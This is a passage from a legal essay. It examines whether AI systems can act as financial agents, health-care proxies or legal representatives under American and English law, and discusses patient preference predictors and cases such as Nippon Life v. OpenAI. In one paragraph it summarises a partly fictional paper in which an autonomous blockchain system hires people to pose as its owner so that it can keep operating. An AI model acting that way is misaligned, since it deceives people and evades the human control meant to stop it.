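Even if a court decided that software fit the definitions, it would have trouble finding that the software had accepted the role. A person accepts by exercising authority or by other conduct that indicates acceptance. If the system logs in to Ruth's bank and pays the electric bill, it has done what a human would do. But fiduciary duties begin at acceptance, and the official comment quotes the legal scholar Karen Boxx, who thinks they should bind only someone who knows of the role and "is able to accept responsibility." Paying a bill does not show that a program can accept responsibility.

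Three duties are mandatory. The agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. The agent must also act in good faith and stay within the authority granted. Other duties, including loyalty, care and keeping records, apply unless the power of attorney changes them. Ruth's system might keep better records than her nephew would. But an agent who violates the act must restore the principal's property to the value it would have had without the violation, and the system has no assets to do this with.

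Banks would have good reason to refuse a power of attorney that names software as the agent. In a survey that the drafters used, 63% of respondents reported occasional difficulty in getting even ordinary powers of attorney accepted, and 17% reported frequent difficulty. To encourage acceptance, the act lets a bank that accepts a notarized power in good faith rely on it unless the bank actually knows of a problem, and a bank that wrongly refuses one may have to pay the other side's legal fees. But a bank may refuse a power that it believes in good faith is invalid. It may also ask the agent to certify facts under penalty of perjury, which software cannot do.

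The bank's protection could still hurt Ruth if the system is called, say, Morgan Ellis and the clerk takes it for a human being. The bank would probably be safe in following its instructions until it learned that Morgan Ellis was software, and Ruth would bear any loss, because the act puts the risk of an invalid document on the principal. The bank's protection depends on what the employee who handles the transaction actually knows. If the bank checks documents with its own software, there may be no such employee, and the act has no rule for that case.

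### What happens after the appointment fails

Ruth can sign a new document if she discovers the mistake while she still has capacity. If a stroke has left her without capacity, she has to rely on the other provisions of the first document.

A successor agent is the easiest solution. The act lets a successor take over if the first agent "is not qualified to serve," which describes an AI system well. A court would have little reason to defeat Ruth's backup plan on the theory that a program was never an agent and so cannot have a successor. Her nephew could also act if she had named him as a coagent with the system, because each coagent can normally act alone. It would be harder for him to act if she had required them to act together.

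If she named nobody else, her family would have to ask a court to appoint a guardian or conservator to manage her property, which the power of attorney was meant to avoid. The form lets her nominate someone for that role, and an optional clause in the act normally requires the court to appoint that person. It is unclear whether the nomination still counts if the document doesn't validly appoint an agent, though a judge would probably give it weight as evidence of what she wanted.

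Ruth could avoid the problem by naming the company that provides the system as her agent, since a company is a person. The company would have to accept, and would then owe her the act's duties. Other state laws might also require it to have a license. The act would not make the company liable solely for benefiting from a transaction that it handled with care and in her best interest.

A provider might become Ruth's agent without the form. Under the act, a power of attorney is any record that authorizes an agent to act in the principal's place, whatever the parties call it. Ruth can sign one electronically. Stern and Greenwood found providers whose terms already describe an agency relationship. If Ruth clicked to accept such terms for a service that manages her accounts, she may have signed a power of attorney, and it would be durable by default. The provider would keep its authority after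 her stroke, along with duties that its terms could not remove. No court appears to have considered this argument. A provider could weaken it by stating that it only licenses software, or that any authority ends when the customer loses capacity.

### A human agent who follows the software

Suppose Ruth names her nephew instead and adds an instruction: "Invest my savings as my AI system recommends." The appointment is valid, and the wording of the instruction determines how far it binds him.

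If she had written that he may buy *only* funds the system recommends, she would have limited his authority to those funds. An instruction to follow the recommendations is better read as evidence of her expectations. Her expectations come before his own view of her best interest, because the drafters preferred substituted judgment, or deciding as the principal would have decided. If the system recommends a bond fund and he would rather buy shares, he should buy the bond fund. But only her reasonable expectations count, so if the system recommends putting all $200,000 into one cryptocurrency, he should probably refuse, unless Ruth herself used to invest that way.

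Following the instruction will often satisfy the duty of care, but not always. The nephew knows things that the system may not, such as that Ruth needs $30,000 for a care home next month. He may also know that her will leaves a lake cabin to a friend. Unless the document provides otherwise, he must try to preserve her estate plan where that is consistent with her best interest, so he should consider the will before following a recommendation to sell the cabin.

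Ruth can lower the standard by writing that he need not check the recommendations, or by releasing him from liability for mistakes. A release does not cover dishonesty, improper motives or "reckless indifference" to her interests. It would probably protect him if he missed an error in a long report, but might not if he ignored several warnings from the provider that the system was misreading account balances.

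The nephew could also leave the trading to someone else. He needs express permission to delegate his authority, but a general grant of authority lets him hire a "discretionary investment manager," who makes the investment decisions. He is not liable for the manager's mistakes if he takes care in choosing and monitoring the manager. This protection applies when he hires another "person," so he, like a trustee, is safer hiring a firm that uses an AI system than letting the system trade directly.

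A power of attorney doesn't expire just because it is old, so an instruction Ruth wrote in 2026 could still apply in 2040. By then the provider may have replaced the model many times, or started taking commissions from fund companies. The nephew would have to decide whether the product is still the one she trusted. If he is unsure, he can ask a court to interpret the document.

### England and Wales

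In England and Wales, people plan for incapacity with a lasting power of attorney under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The person who receives the power is called the donee, and the document has no effect until it is officially registered.

Under the current section 10 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 (*Persons who lack capacity*), a donee must be an individual aged 18 or over or, for property alone, a trust corporation. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* define that term by reference to the Trustee Act 1925, whose definition covers the Public Trustee and certain corporations. Naming the software's provider as donee would therefore usually fail in England and Wales, though it could work in West Virginia. Someone who is bankrupt or under a debt relief order cannot become a donee for property, but the American uniform act has no such rule.

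Mistakes can also have worse consequences under English law. A document that breaks these rules "confers no authority." Suppose Ruth appoints "my nephew and my AI system" without specifying how they should act. The uniform act would let the nephew act alone. English law assumes that the two must act jointly, and no lasting power is created if one joint donee is ineligible. The nephew's appointment would be valid only if Ruth had written that they could act "jointly and severally," meaning together or separately.

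Naming a replacement may not help either. Ruth can name someone to step in if a donee gives up the role, dies, becomes bankrupt or loses capacity, or if their marriage ends. The list does not include a donee who was never eligible. If the AI system is her only first choice, the whole document probably fails, including the replacement's appointment. If officials rejected it at registration while she still had capacity, she could sign another. Otherwise, a court could appoint a deputy to manage her property. According to Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s19*, a deputy must consent to the appointment and must be an adult or, for property, a trust corporation.

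English law would also give less weight to an instruction to follow the system. A donee must respect conditions in the document but must also act in Ruth's best interests. Her past wishes help determine those interests but do not automatically take priority.

### Software that keeps running after incapacity

Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) describes AI that can already pay bills, move money and make financial decisions for people. Suppose Ruth has not signed a power of attorney, but her AI system has access to her accounts, pays her mortgage each month and adjusts her investments. If she has a stroke and the system carries on, no statute appears to specify when it has to stop.

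If the nephew were managing Ruth's money under a power that was not durable, her incapacity would end his authority, though anything he did in good faith before learning of it would still bind her. This rule suits software poorly because it assumes that an agent who learns of the incapacity will stop. Ruth's system might receive and pay the hospital's bill but continue trading.

If the system is a tool, it had no authority that could end. This seems right for the July 1 mortgage payment, which is much like an automatic payment she set up in May. It is less convincing if the system sells her bond fund in September and buys shares in a start-up. Under UETA, her intention comes from setting up and using the system, which she did with full capacity. But courts normally judge a person's capacity at the time the contract is made, and in September she could not have stopped this one. A court could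 reasonably uphold the payments she had specifically arranged and be more skeptical of later choices the system made by itself. It would still be reluctant to undo a trade with a stranger on a stock exchange.

Ruth's bank is unlikely to refund the losses. As with the twelve laptops, she stays responsible until the bank has notice that she has revoked permission, and after her stroke she can no longer give that notice. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) adds an exception for cases where the bank broke its own security procedures.

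The nephew could give it if he held a durable power over her bank accounts, because the uniform act would let him change her banking arrangements and cancel her contracts. If he knew about the system and left it running, his duty of care would include monitoring it. A durable power of attorney is therefore useful even for someone whose software already does all the work, because it gives a human the legal power to switch the software off. Ruth could also set the system to stop unless she checks in every 30 days, but then it might stop paying for her home insurance while she was in the hospital.

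### After death

Every power of attorney ends when the principal dies, even a durable one. Under the uniform act, however, if the nephew sells Ruth's car in good faith before he hears of her death, the sale binds her estate. The sale may also bind the estate if he knows of her death but the buyer does not.

These rules protect people who act under a power of attorney, so they do not directly cover a system that never had one. If the system orders a $900 television three weeks after the funeral, it is hard to call the order Ruth's act. Under traditional contract law, an offer also lapses when the person making it dies, even if the other side does not know. On that view there is no sale, and the shop can only ask for its television back. A court might instead apply the rule for human agents and protect the shop, which had no way to know that its customer was dead.

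The Uniform Commercial Code addresses a similar problem with checks. A bank can keep paying a customer's checks until it learns of the customer's death and has had a reasonable chance to act. Even after it learns of the death, it can generally pay checks that the customer wrote while alive for ten days after the date of death. Payments that Ruth had scheduled resemble those checks, but purchases that the system chose after her death do not, because she never gave an order for them.

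An executor (the person who settles an estate) can stop most systems by closing the accounts. This may not work if the system controls its own money on a blockchain. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) points out that nothing on a blockchain distinguishes a dead owner from a sleeping one. Such a system halts only when it cannot pay for its next transaction, and anyone can restart it by sending it money. Ruth's estate might legally own the funds, but her executor could not reach them without the digital keys.

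Hu and Fangting's paper, which is partly fiction, describes an imagined technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every such system to have a human owner and a named heir. In its scenarios for evading the standard, thieves bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, and a system hires people to pose as its owner. A better registry would therefore not be enough, because somebody would still have to check that the owner was real.

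*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that would start work when its user dies and carry out her wishes indefinitely. A power of attorney could not authorize this, because it ends when the person who granted it dies. The user would need a will or a trust, with a human being or a company as executor or trustee.

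## Health-care proxies

American statutes generally require a health-care agent or proxy, who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot make them, to be a human being. A company can manage a person's money under a power of attorney, but in Delaware it cannot decide whether that person has brain surgery. These statutes leave less room for software than the law on contracts, investments or property. Many patients need a proxy. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lacked the capacity to make key medical decisions at the time.

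### Who may decide for a patient

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023) defines an agent as an "individual," a word that courts normally read to mean a human being. The Act defines "individual" as "an adult or emancipated minor," which leaves little room to argue that the word covers software.

The act's definition of "person" is much broader and includes businesses, nonprofits and any "other legal entity." The drafters used "person" for a guardian, whom a court appoints under other law, but "individual" for an agent, so the narrower word looks deliberate. An organization could not be Ruth's agent, even if a state's guardianship law allowed it to be her guardian.

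The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 12 And Title 16* (2024) kept all of these definitions. It became law on September 30, 2024, according to the Cape Gazette's *Five Things to Know About the New Law* (2025). Utah's version also limits "individual" to adults and emancipated minors.

Other laws exclude software in different words. The *Oklahoma Health Care Agent Act* (Oklahoma Statutes, 2023) also requires the agent to be an individual, and it limits "person," which usually includes companies, to people aged 18 or over and some minors. New York requires the agent to be an adult, or a minor who is married or has a child. Bailly (2020) explains in *Healthcare Proxies* that someone who is already the agent of ten people in New York cannot become the agent of another unless the two are related. This limit would prevent an AI system from acting for large numbers of unrelated users,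 even if it counted as an adult.

In England and Wales, only an adult human being can hold power over another person's personal welfare, which includes medical treatment. The exception for trust corporations covers only the management of property.

If Ruth appoints nobody, the uniform act supplies a default surrogate. An adult she has identified comes first, even if she only named them to her doctor. Her spouse is next, followed by her adult children and parents, a partner she lives with, her siblings, and her grandchildren and grandparents. The remaining categories, in order, are adults who have regularly helped her make decisions, some stepchildren, and any adult who has shown special care for her and knows her values. Ruth's nephew would usually have to qualify through the last category. Every category requires an adult, so her AI system would not qualify even if it could describe her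 values better than he could.

If a patient has nobody else to make a decision, Utah Code also allows a physician who is not treating the patient to make it, provided the hospital's ethics committee agrees to the choice of physician. Utah's legislature gave the decision to a human even in this situation, where software might seem most useful.

The Uniform Law Commission preferred a fixed list to letting doctors choose the surrogate, partly because a surrogate is supposed to be a check on doctors. For similar reasons, the act generally bars a nursing home's owners, employees and contractors from being a resident's agent unless they are related to the resident. If a hospital supplied the software that advised its patients' families, it would create a similar conflict of interest, though the act does not address this.

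### How well people guess

Substituted judgment is the main standard for medical decisions, and it also guides agents under financial powers of attorney. Under the uniform act, Ruth's nephew must follow her written directions and any other wishes he knows or can reasonably find out. If he can find none that bear on the decision, he must choose what he thinks is in her best interest. In doing so, he must give the most weight to what she is communicating now, in words or otherwise, and consider her values and the risks and benefits of the treatment.

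*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a systematic review of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The review covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked the patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in various imagined situations, 151 in all, and separately asked the surrogates to predict the answers. Across 19,526 paired responses, the surrogates' predictions were correct about 68% of the time.

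Surrogates chosen by patients predicted the patients' wishes no better than those the law would have assigned. Discussing those wishes beforehand did not help either, and research on couples cited in *I Wish I Knew* found that planning for future care did not reliably help people report their partner's preferences. Several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, give a wider range, citing research in which families and surrogates were wrong in one-third to one-half of cases. The lower error rate roughly matches the review's average. On a yes-or-no question, surrogates do no better than chance only at the worst end of the range, where they are wrong half the time.

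Results also depend on what researchers ask. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35% of pairs agreed on the goals of care at the end of life. More than 90% of the situations in the systematic review involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment, so two-thirds is a reasonable estimate for such decisions but may not apply to others.

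Some of the errors may come from surrogates who know what the patient would want but choose differently. In another study cited there, 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. For example, a daughter who wants her father to live may agree to a ventilator even though she knows he would refuse it.

A coin flip is also a poor baseline, because people's preferences are not evenly split. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A stranger who guessed "no" for every respondent would have been right three times out of four.

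### Software that predicts what patients want

Shalowitz and colleagues turned this observation into a simple predictor. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse. It used no information about the individual patient. In the situations where it could be compared with surrogates, it was right 78.5% of the time and they were right 78.4%.

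This was a rough test. The surrogates did better here than in the full review, probably because the comparison used easier questions. Many of the situations gave no numerical odds, so the researchers had the predictor refuse treatment when the patient's prospects were described negatively. Still, the result casts some doubt on the usual argument that relatives should decide because they know the patient best.

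Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version in 2014, the Patient Preference Predictor. It would use large surveys to link people's age, religion, education and other characteristics to the treatments they say they would want. For a patient like Ruth, its output would be a probability, for example an 80% chance that she would refuse surgery. Funer and Hempeler describe three ways that Rid and Wendler thought hospitals could use it:

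- as an aid to discussion between the doctors and the surrogate
- as a weak default, which doctors would follow unless the surrogate objected
- as a strong default, which they would follow unless there was a compelling reason to think it conflicted with the patient's values

The uniform act allows the discussion aid, since a surrogate can consult whatever helps. The defaults are harder to reconcile with the act, because it requires the surrogate to make the decision, and failing to object to a computer's answer is not clearly a decision. A strong default could also override a surrogate who was acting properly. Another proposal would authorize an "autonomy algorithm" to make the decision if no legally authorized surrogate exists. A legislature would have to change the law to allow that.

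The newest proposal is the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. It would train a language model on a patient's own emails, social media posts, medical records and similar material, and ask the model what the patient would choose. Its proponents have not finished building one. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar prototype, which reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. Two of the prototype's developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier doubted that a P4 could overcome its technical problems in the near future.

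That is slightly above the surrogates' 68%, but the two figures come from different people answering different questions. The 2007 predictor, which used no information about the patients, scored higher than both, but on easier questions. A convincing test would give the same cases to the software, the patients' own surrogates and a simple rule based on what most people want.

Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. That means the model matched people's survey answers 85% as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later, so the figure is not comparable to the others.

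No predictor can be perfect if patients' preferences change. Prince and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care are stable over time. A model trained on what Ruth wrote at 50 might describe her accurately at that age but be wrong about her at 70.

### Arguments over predictors

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviews the published arguments for and against AI predictors of patients' preferences. It covers 16 relevant publications, half of them commentaries. Supporters argue that predictors could be more accurate than relatives, spare relatives some of the stress of a life-or-death decision, and save money by avoiding unnecessary treatment. Critics worry about bias, privacy, patient autonomy, unexplained answers and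 the loss of human contact. The review contains more arguments against predictors than for them, but does not assess how good the arguments are.

The claim that predictors save money could also count against them. Refolo and colleagues report a study of 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported using predictors. One objection was that hospitals could use them to limit expensive treatment. If a hospital both chose the predictor and paid for the patient's care, the family would have good reason to ask who had tested it. In a survey of 1,169 people, 78.9% said they would want a predictor to help decide their care if a car accident left them incapacitated.

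Bias is especially hard to address in software that predicts patients' treatment preferences. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects cultural differences and historical mistrust of medicine. A predictor trained on these orders could not easily distinguish a sincere preference for resuscitation from a fear that doctors would give up too soon. If it ignored race and ethnicity, it might instead apply the majority's preferences to everyone.

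Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) fails whether or not the patient left useful evidence. Suppose Ruth once wrote to a friend that she never wanted to be on a ventilator as her father had been. Her nephew can read the message, and he will learn more from it than from a model trained on it, because training discards details such as when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking.

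If Ruth wrote nothing relevant, the model will still give an answer that sounds like her, but it will be based on patterns in other people's writing. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. An answer based on such a pattern would be no more personal than one based on a survey, and more misleading, because the family would think it came from Ruth's own values.

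Marchegiani's alternative is a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search the patient's messages and records for relevant statements, then show the original words with their date, source and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would decide how much weight to give the statements.

Earp and colleagues published their defense a month before this argument appeared, so it is only an indirect reply. They respond to critics in general by pointing out that no method can establish for certain what an incapacitated patient would have wanted, so researchers should test predictors against the alternatives. This is a good answer to doubts about accuracy, but it does not address Marchegiani's other objection, that even a correct guess based on Ruth's taste in films would not respect her reasons.

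Evidence of a patient's wishes usually exists but is rarely decisive. Ruth may have left 200 remarks about her independence, her father's nursing home and her dislike of hospitals, none of which mentions surgery. A retrieval system could find them, but her nephew would still have to work out what they imply about surgery, and people in his position are often wrong. A model might do this better. The most useful system would probably find the remarks, predict what Ruth would want and show which remarks it relied on. If it found none, it should indicate that its answer came from population data.

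The uniform act gives some support for searching for original statements, because it requires an agent to follow wishes that are "reasonably ascertainable." If software can search twenty years of email in five minutes, the nephew may be expected to find a wish recorded there. The act also lets him receive Ruth's medical records and consent to their disclosure once she lacks capacity, so he could give them to an AI system to search. Access to her email depends on other law.

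A written directive takes priority over a prediction of what the patient would have chosen, however accurate the prediction. Funer and Hempeler reason that a directive is direct evidence of what the patient wanted and that signing one is itself a choice, whereas a prediction is only an estimate.

### Three documents

Suppose a stroke leaves Ruth unconscious in Delaware, and her surgeon must choose between an operation and drugs. The surgeon finds one of these signed and witnessed statements in her file:

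1. "I appoint my AI system as my health-care agent."
2. "I appoint my nephew as my health-care agent. He must consult my AI system before deciding."
3. "If I cannot decide for myself, give me whatever treatment my AI system recommends."

No court appears to have ruled on any document like these, but the statute largely settles the first two.

If Ruth named an AI system as her agent, the appointment is void because the system is not an individual. If she also named her nephew as an alternate, he can probably take over, like a successor under a financial power, because the act lets an alternate serve when the first agent is "unable to act." If she named no alternate, the surgeon should look for a default surrogate.

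The rest of her form can still be valid. If she wrote that staying alive with severe mental limitations was not important to her, the surrogate has to respect that. Her choice of an AI system is also some evidence of how she wanted the decision made, so the surrogate could reasonably ask the system for information. But if she added that none of her relatives should decide for her, she may have disqualified them all, and a court might have to appoint a guardian.

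The surgeon should not treat the system's answer as consent. The act protects a doctor who in good faith follows a decision by "another person" whom the doctor reasonably believes to have authority, but software is not a person. It also protects a doctor who follows a directive they reasonably believe is valid, but that belief would be hard to defend when the form names a program. Refusing to follow the appointment is much safer, because the act protects refusals based on a reasonable belief that a directive is invalid. If there is no time to find anybody, the ordinary rules on emergency treatment without consent still apply.

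Ruth can validly appoint her nephew as her health-care agent and require him to consult a software system. The act lets her give instructions on "how a health-care decision will be made," which is broad enough to cover consulting software. Her nephew should therefore consult the system if he can, but her instruction doesn't require him to follow its advice. If it recommends drugs and he knows that she would have wanted the operation, he should choose the operation. If the system's provider has gone out of business, he should decide without it.

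It would be riskier for him to approve the system's decisions without thinking about them. The act requires him to follow Ruth's wishes and, if he can't find any, to make his own "determination" of her best interest. Unlike the act on financial powers, it does not list delegation among an agent's powers. A court could stop him from deciding if he was unwilling or unable to do this job. But if he makes a good-faith effort, he is immune from liability for the decision, even if others would find it unreasonable.

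The surgeon can safely follow the nephew's decision if it seems to be within his authority. The act does not require doctors to check whether an agent consulted every person or system the patient listed. If the surgeon learns that the nephew never asked the system, the best response is to remind him of Ruth's instruction. The surgeon should not bypass him and follow the system.

**An instruction to do what the system recommends** is the hardest of the three cases, because it does not name the system as an agent. Ruth could argue that it is a health-care instruction, which needs no witness and can be oral. Such an instruction can express preferences about how a decision will be made, and it can be made conditional on an event. On this reading, the system's recommendation is that event, and doctors generally have to comply with the instruction.

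The argument against treating Ruth's sentence as a binding instruction is probably stronger. To give a valid instruction, she must understand the main risks and benefits of "the choices expressed in the instruction," but her sentence expresses no choice between surgery and drugs and leaves that choice to the software. If the sentence were binding, anyone could avoid the rule that agents must be individuals by calling the appointment an instruction. A court would probably treat her sentence as evidence of what she wanted and leave the decision to a human surrogate.

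English law is clearer. An advance decision can refuse treatment but cannot demand it, and it must specify the treatment being refused. Ruth's sentence would not qualify, though doctors would have to consider it as a statement of her wishes.

In Delaware, the surgeon has reason to worry about both following the instruction and ignoring it. The uniform act suggests damages of at least $50,000 when a doctor intentionally violates their duties, which include following valid instructions, and Utah adopted that figure. But the act also protects a doctor who refuses in good faith because they reasonably believe the directive is invalid. Whatever the instruction means, a doctor may refuse to provide care that violates generally accepted medical standards.

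The safest course is to find Ruth's surrogate and ask how they interpret the instruction. The act requires doctors to follow a surrogate's reasonable interpretation, so the surgeon would then be relying on a person with legal authority. If there is no surrogate, a court can appoint a guardian. The surgeon should be especially reluctant to withdraw life support on the software's recommendation alone, because a mistake would be irreversible.

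Ruth could avoid most of this uncertainty by making the choice herself. She could write that she refuses a ventilator if her doctors, using whatever software they think reliable, put her chance of regaining consciousness below 1%. The decision would still be hers, with the software helping to establish a fact. Earp and colleagues also mention a proposal to have a P4 draft a directive while the patient still has capacity. If Ruth read, corrected and signed the draft, it would be as valid as one she had written without help.

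## Representing someone in court or before a public office

If Ruth appoints her nephew as her health-care agent, he can decide whether she has brain surgery, but he usually cannot argue for her in court. Suppose a builder sues her for $18,000 over a new kitchen. She could sign a power of attorney that lets her nephew settle the claim, and the settlement would bind her. But if he tried to speak for her at a hearing, most judges would stop him because he is not a lawyer, however much authority she had given him.

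Licensing therefore matters more here than agency law. Even if a legislature made Ruth's AI system a person and a court accepted it as her agent, the system would still need a license to practice law, and no American state appears to license software. Passing the bar exam is not enough. In its complaint against OpenAI, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) acknowledges that ChatGPT passed the Uniform Bar Examination with a score of 297. But the federal trial court in Chicago, for instance, admits only people who already belong to a bar and are "of good moral character."

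The restriction dates back to at least 1841, when the Illinois Supreme Court refused in *Robb v. Smith* to accept a legal paper signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. The court said the licensing law protected litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders," according to Kalish (2026) in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. By contrast, an 1842 New Hampshire law let any citizen over 21 practice law, and Indiana's 1851 constitution let every voter do so. A state could presumably change its rules again to let software represent people.

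For now, courts generally let Ruth use software to draft papers that she signs herself, and let her lawyer use it under the lawyer's supervision. They do not let software appear in the lawyer's place. The main dispute is whether a company that supplies drafting software to people like Ruth is practicing law.

### Representing oneself

A federal statute lets parties conduct their own cases "personally or by counsel," and state courts have similar rules. The right to appear without a lawyer belongs to human beings, so a company generally has to hire one, as the Supreme Court noted in *Rowland*, the case about prisoners' court fees.

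Someone who represents herself does not need a license, because practicing law means acting for another person. The comments to Utah's rule, reproduced in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), state this expressly. Ruth can therefore ask an AI system to explain the builder's claim, draft her answer and rehearse her argument with her. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers.

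Ruth remains responsible for what she files. In federal court, a party without a lawyer must personally sign every paper. By filing it, she certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have a basis in law or in a serious case for changing it. If her system produces a fake precedent and she files it without checking, the judge can penalize her.

Jerome Dewald tried to have an AI avatar present his argument to a New York appeals court, where he was representing himself in an employment dispute. The court had allowed him to play a video as part of his argument. The video, played on March 26, 2025, began with a man much younger than Dewald saying "May it please the court" (Zelle LLP's *AI Avatar Does NOT, In Fact, Please the Court*). Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether the man was Dewald's lawyer. When Dewald replied that he had generated him with AI,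 she had the video switched off and told Dewald that she did not appreciate being misled. Neumeister (2025) reports in *A man who used an AI avatar in court* that Dewald had thought the avatar would present his argument well.

The incident is weaker authority than it seems, because the judges objected mainly to the deception and did not rule on avatars. The avatar was also delivering a speech prepared in advance, not deciding what to argue for Dewald. A court might let someone with a speech impairment use an openly synthetic voice to read her own words. It would be much less likely to accept a system that composed answers to the judge's questions, because the judge would then be questioning the software instead of her.

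### Practicing law without a license

Definitions of legal practice cover much more than work in court. In Illinois they include "all advice to clients" and everything done for them in matters connected with the law. Utah's definition includes informing, advising or drafting documents for another person by applying the law to that person's circumstances. An AI system that tells Ruth that the builder waited too long to sue seems to do this.

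Nippon Life's case against OpenAI could show whether that makes the provider an unlicensed lawyer. The insurer alleges the following. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life in January 2024 and gave up any further claims. A year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case. She showed ChatGPT the correspondence and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her. The answer was yes, and she fired him. With ChatGPT's help she filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the old case (ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*). After the court refused to reopen that case, she added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit.

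Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026, accusing it of interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the courts and practicing law without a license. Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order that OpenAI stop practicing law in Illinois. In May OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that "ChatGPT is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill (RTÉ). The case was still pending in October.

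OpenAI's argument is correct about ChatGPT but does not settle the case, because the defendant is OpenAI. The Illinois statute forbids any unlicensed person to provide legal services "directly or indirectly," and a company can be a person. Kalish thinks that a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. Kalish also accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for describing ChatGPT as a tool that improves access to justice while denying that it knows anything, but these positions are compatible, because a book of legal forms also helps people without knowing anything.

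OpenAI's better argument is that Dela Torre was representing herself and used ChatGPT as her tool, much as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's customers as the ones who visited Amazon. American courts have generally allowed publishers to sell legal guides to the public, but a guide gives every reader the same text. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the operator of a bankruptcy website had practiced law without a license under California law. Its software chose which legal exemptions a customer should claim, and the site presented the program as an expert. ChatGPT's advice to Dela Torre was at least as specific to her situation, though a general-purpose chatbot might not be presented as a bankruptcy expert.

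Nippon Life's complaint about unlicensed practice is also unusual because the insurer was Dela Torre's opponent, not the person receiving the advice. The court in *Robb* wanted to protect litigants from bad representatives, while Nippon Life wants to protect itself from a litigant who might have given up sooner without software. A judge could decide that OpenAI had broken the licensing law and still refuse to award the insurer damages.

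### DoNotPay

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, had an easier case against DoNotPay because it did not have to define legal practice. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer." According to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company presented the service as an "AI lawyer" that could perform legal work. In 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, planned to feed arguments to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. He dropped the plan after bar officials, by his account, threatened him with jail.

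The FTC charged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check its quality. Under the final order, the company had to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming without evidence that its service performs as well as a human lawyer. The FTC told people who had commented on the draft order that the restriction also covers comparisons with other professional services.

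The order did not decide whether DoNotPay needed a license. If the company ran a careful test and found that its software drafted demand letters as well as lawyers do, it could advertise the result without violating the order, but it might still be practicing law in Illinois. The law firm MillerKing sued DoNotPay for unlicensed practice, but a federal court dismissed the case because the firm had not shown the kind of injury that would give it standing to sue.

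### Software inside a law firm

Licensing rules are much less of an obstacle when a lawyer answers for the software's work. If Ruth hires a lawyer who uses an AI system to draft her defense, the lawyer represents her and must check the draft. In Florida, a lawyer who signs a filing now vouches that they have verified the legal authorities in it, including any that AI produced (State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*). The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its delegates approved in October, also cover verifying AI-assisted work.

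England went further in 2025, when the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorized Garfield.Law, the first purely AI-based firm it had allowed to provide regulated legal services. The firm's service, which is almost entirely software, helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims process, up to trial. Garfield charges £2 for a polite reminder, £7.50 for a formal letter before action, and £50 for a claim form with the details of the claim (Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm*).

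The regulator licensed a firm, Garfield, rather than its software. Garfield takes a step only after the client approves it, and its software cannot propose case law, where language models are especially prone to error. Named solicitors are accountable for the firm's standards (Legal Era). A builder could use Garfield to claim an unpaid bill and could complain about a regulated firm if the software got the amount wrong, but the software would not argue for him at the trial.

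English law also makes it easier to offer legal help without a license. Only authorized people and firms may carry out certain activities, such as conducting litigation, but anyone may give legal advice. ChatGPT's advice to Dela Torre probably would not have broken English licensing rules, though drafting and filing dozens of motions for someone could come closer to conducting litigation.

### Patents and taxes

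Public offices can set their own rules on representation. The US patent office registers practitioners who pass its exam and meet its scientific and character requirements. A registered "patent agent" need not be a lawyer. The Supreme Court held in *Sperry v. Florida* (1963) that a state cannot use its licensing law to stop such an agent from handling patent applications. Congress could presumably authorize software to do this work despite state licensing laws, but it has not done so.

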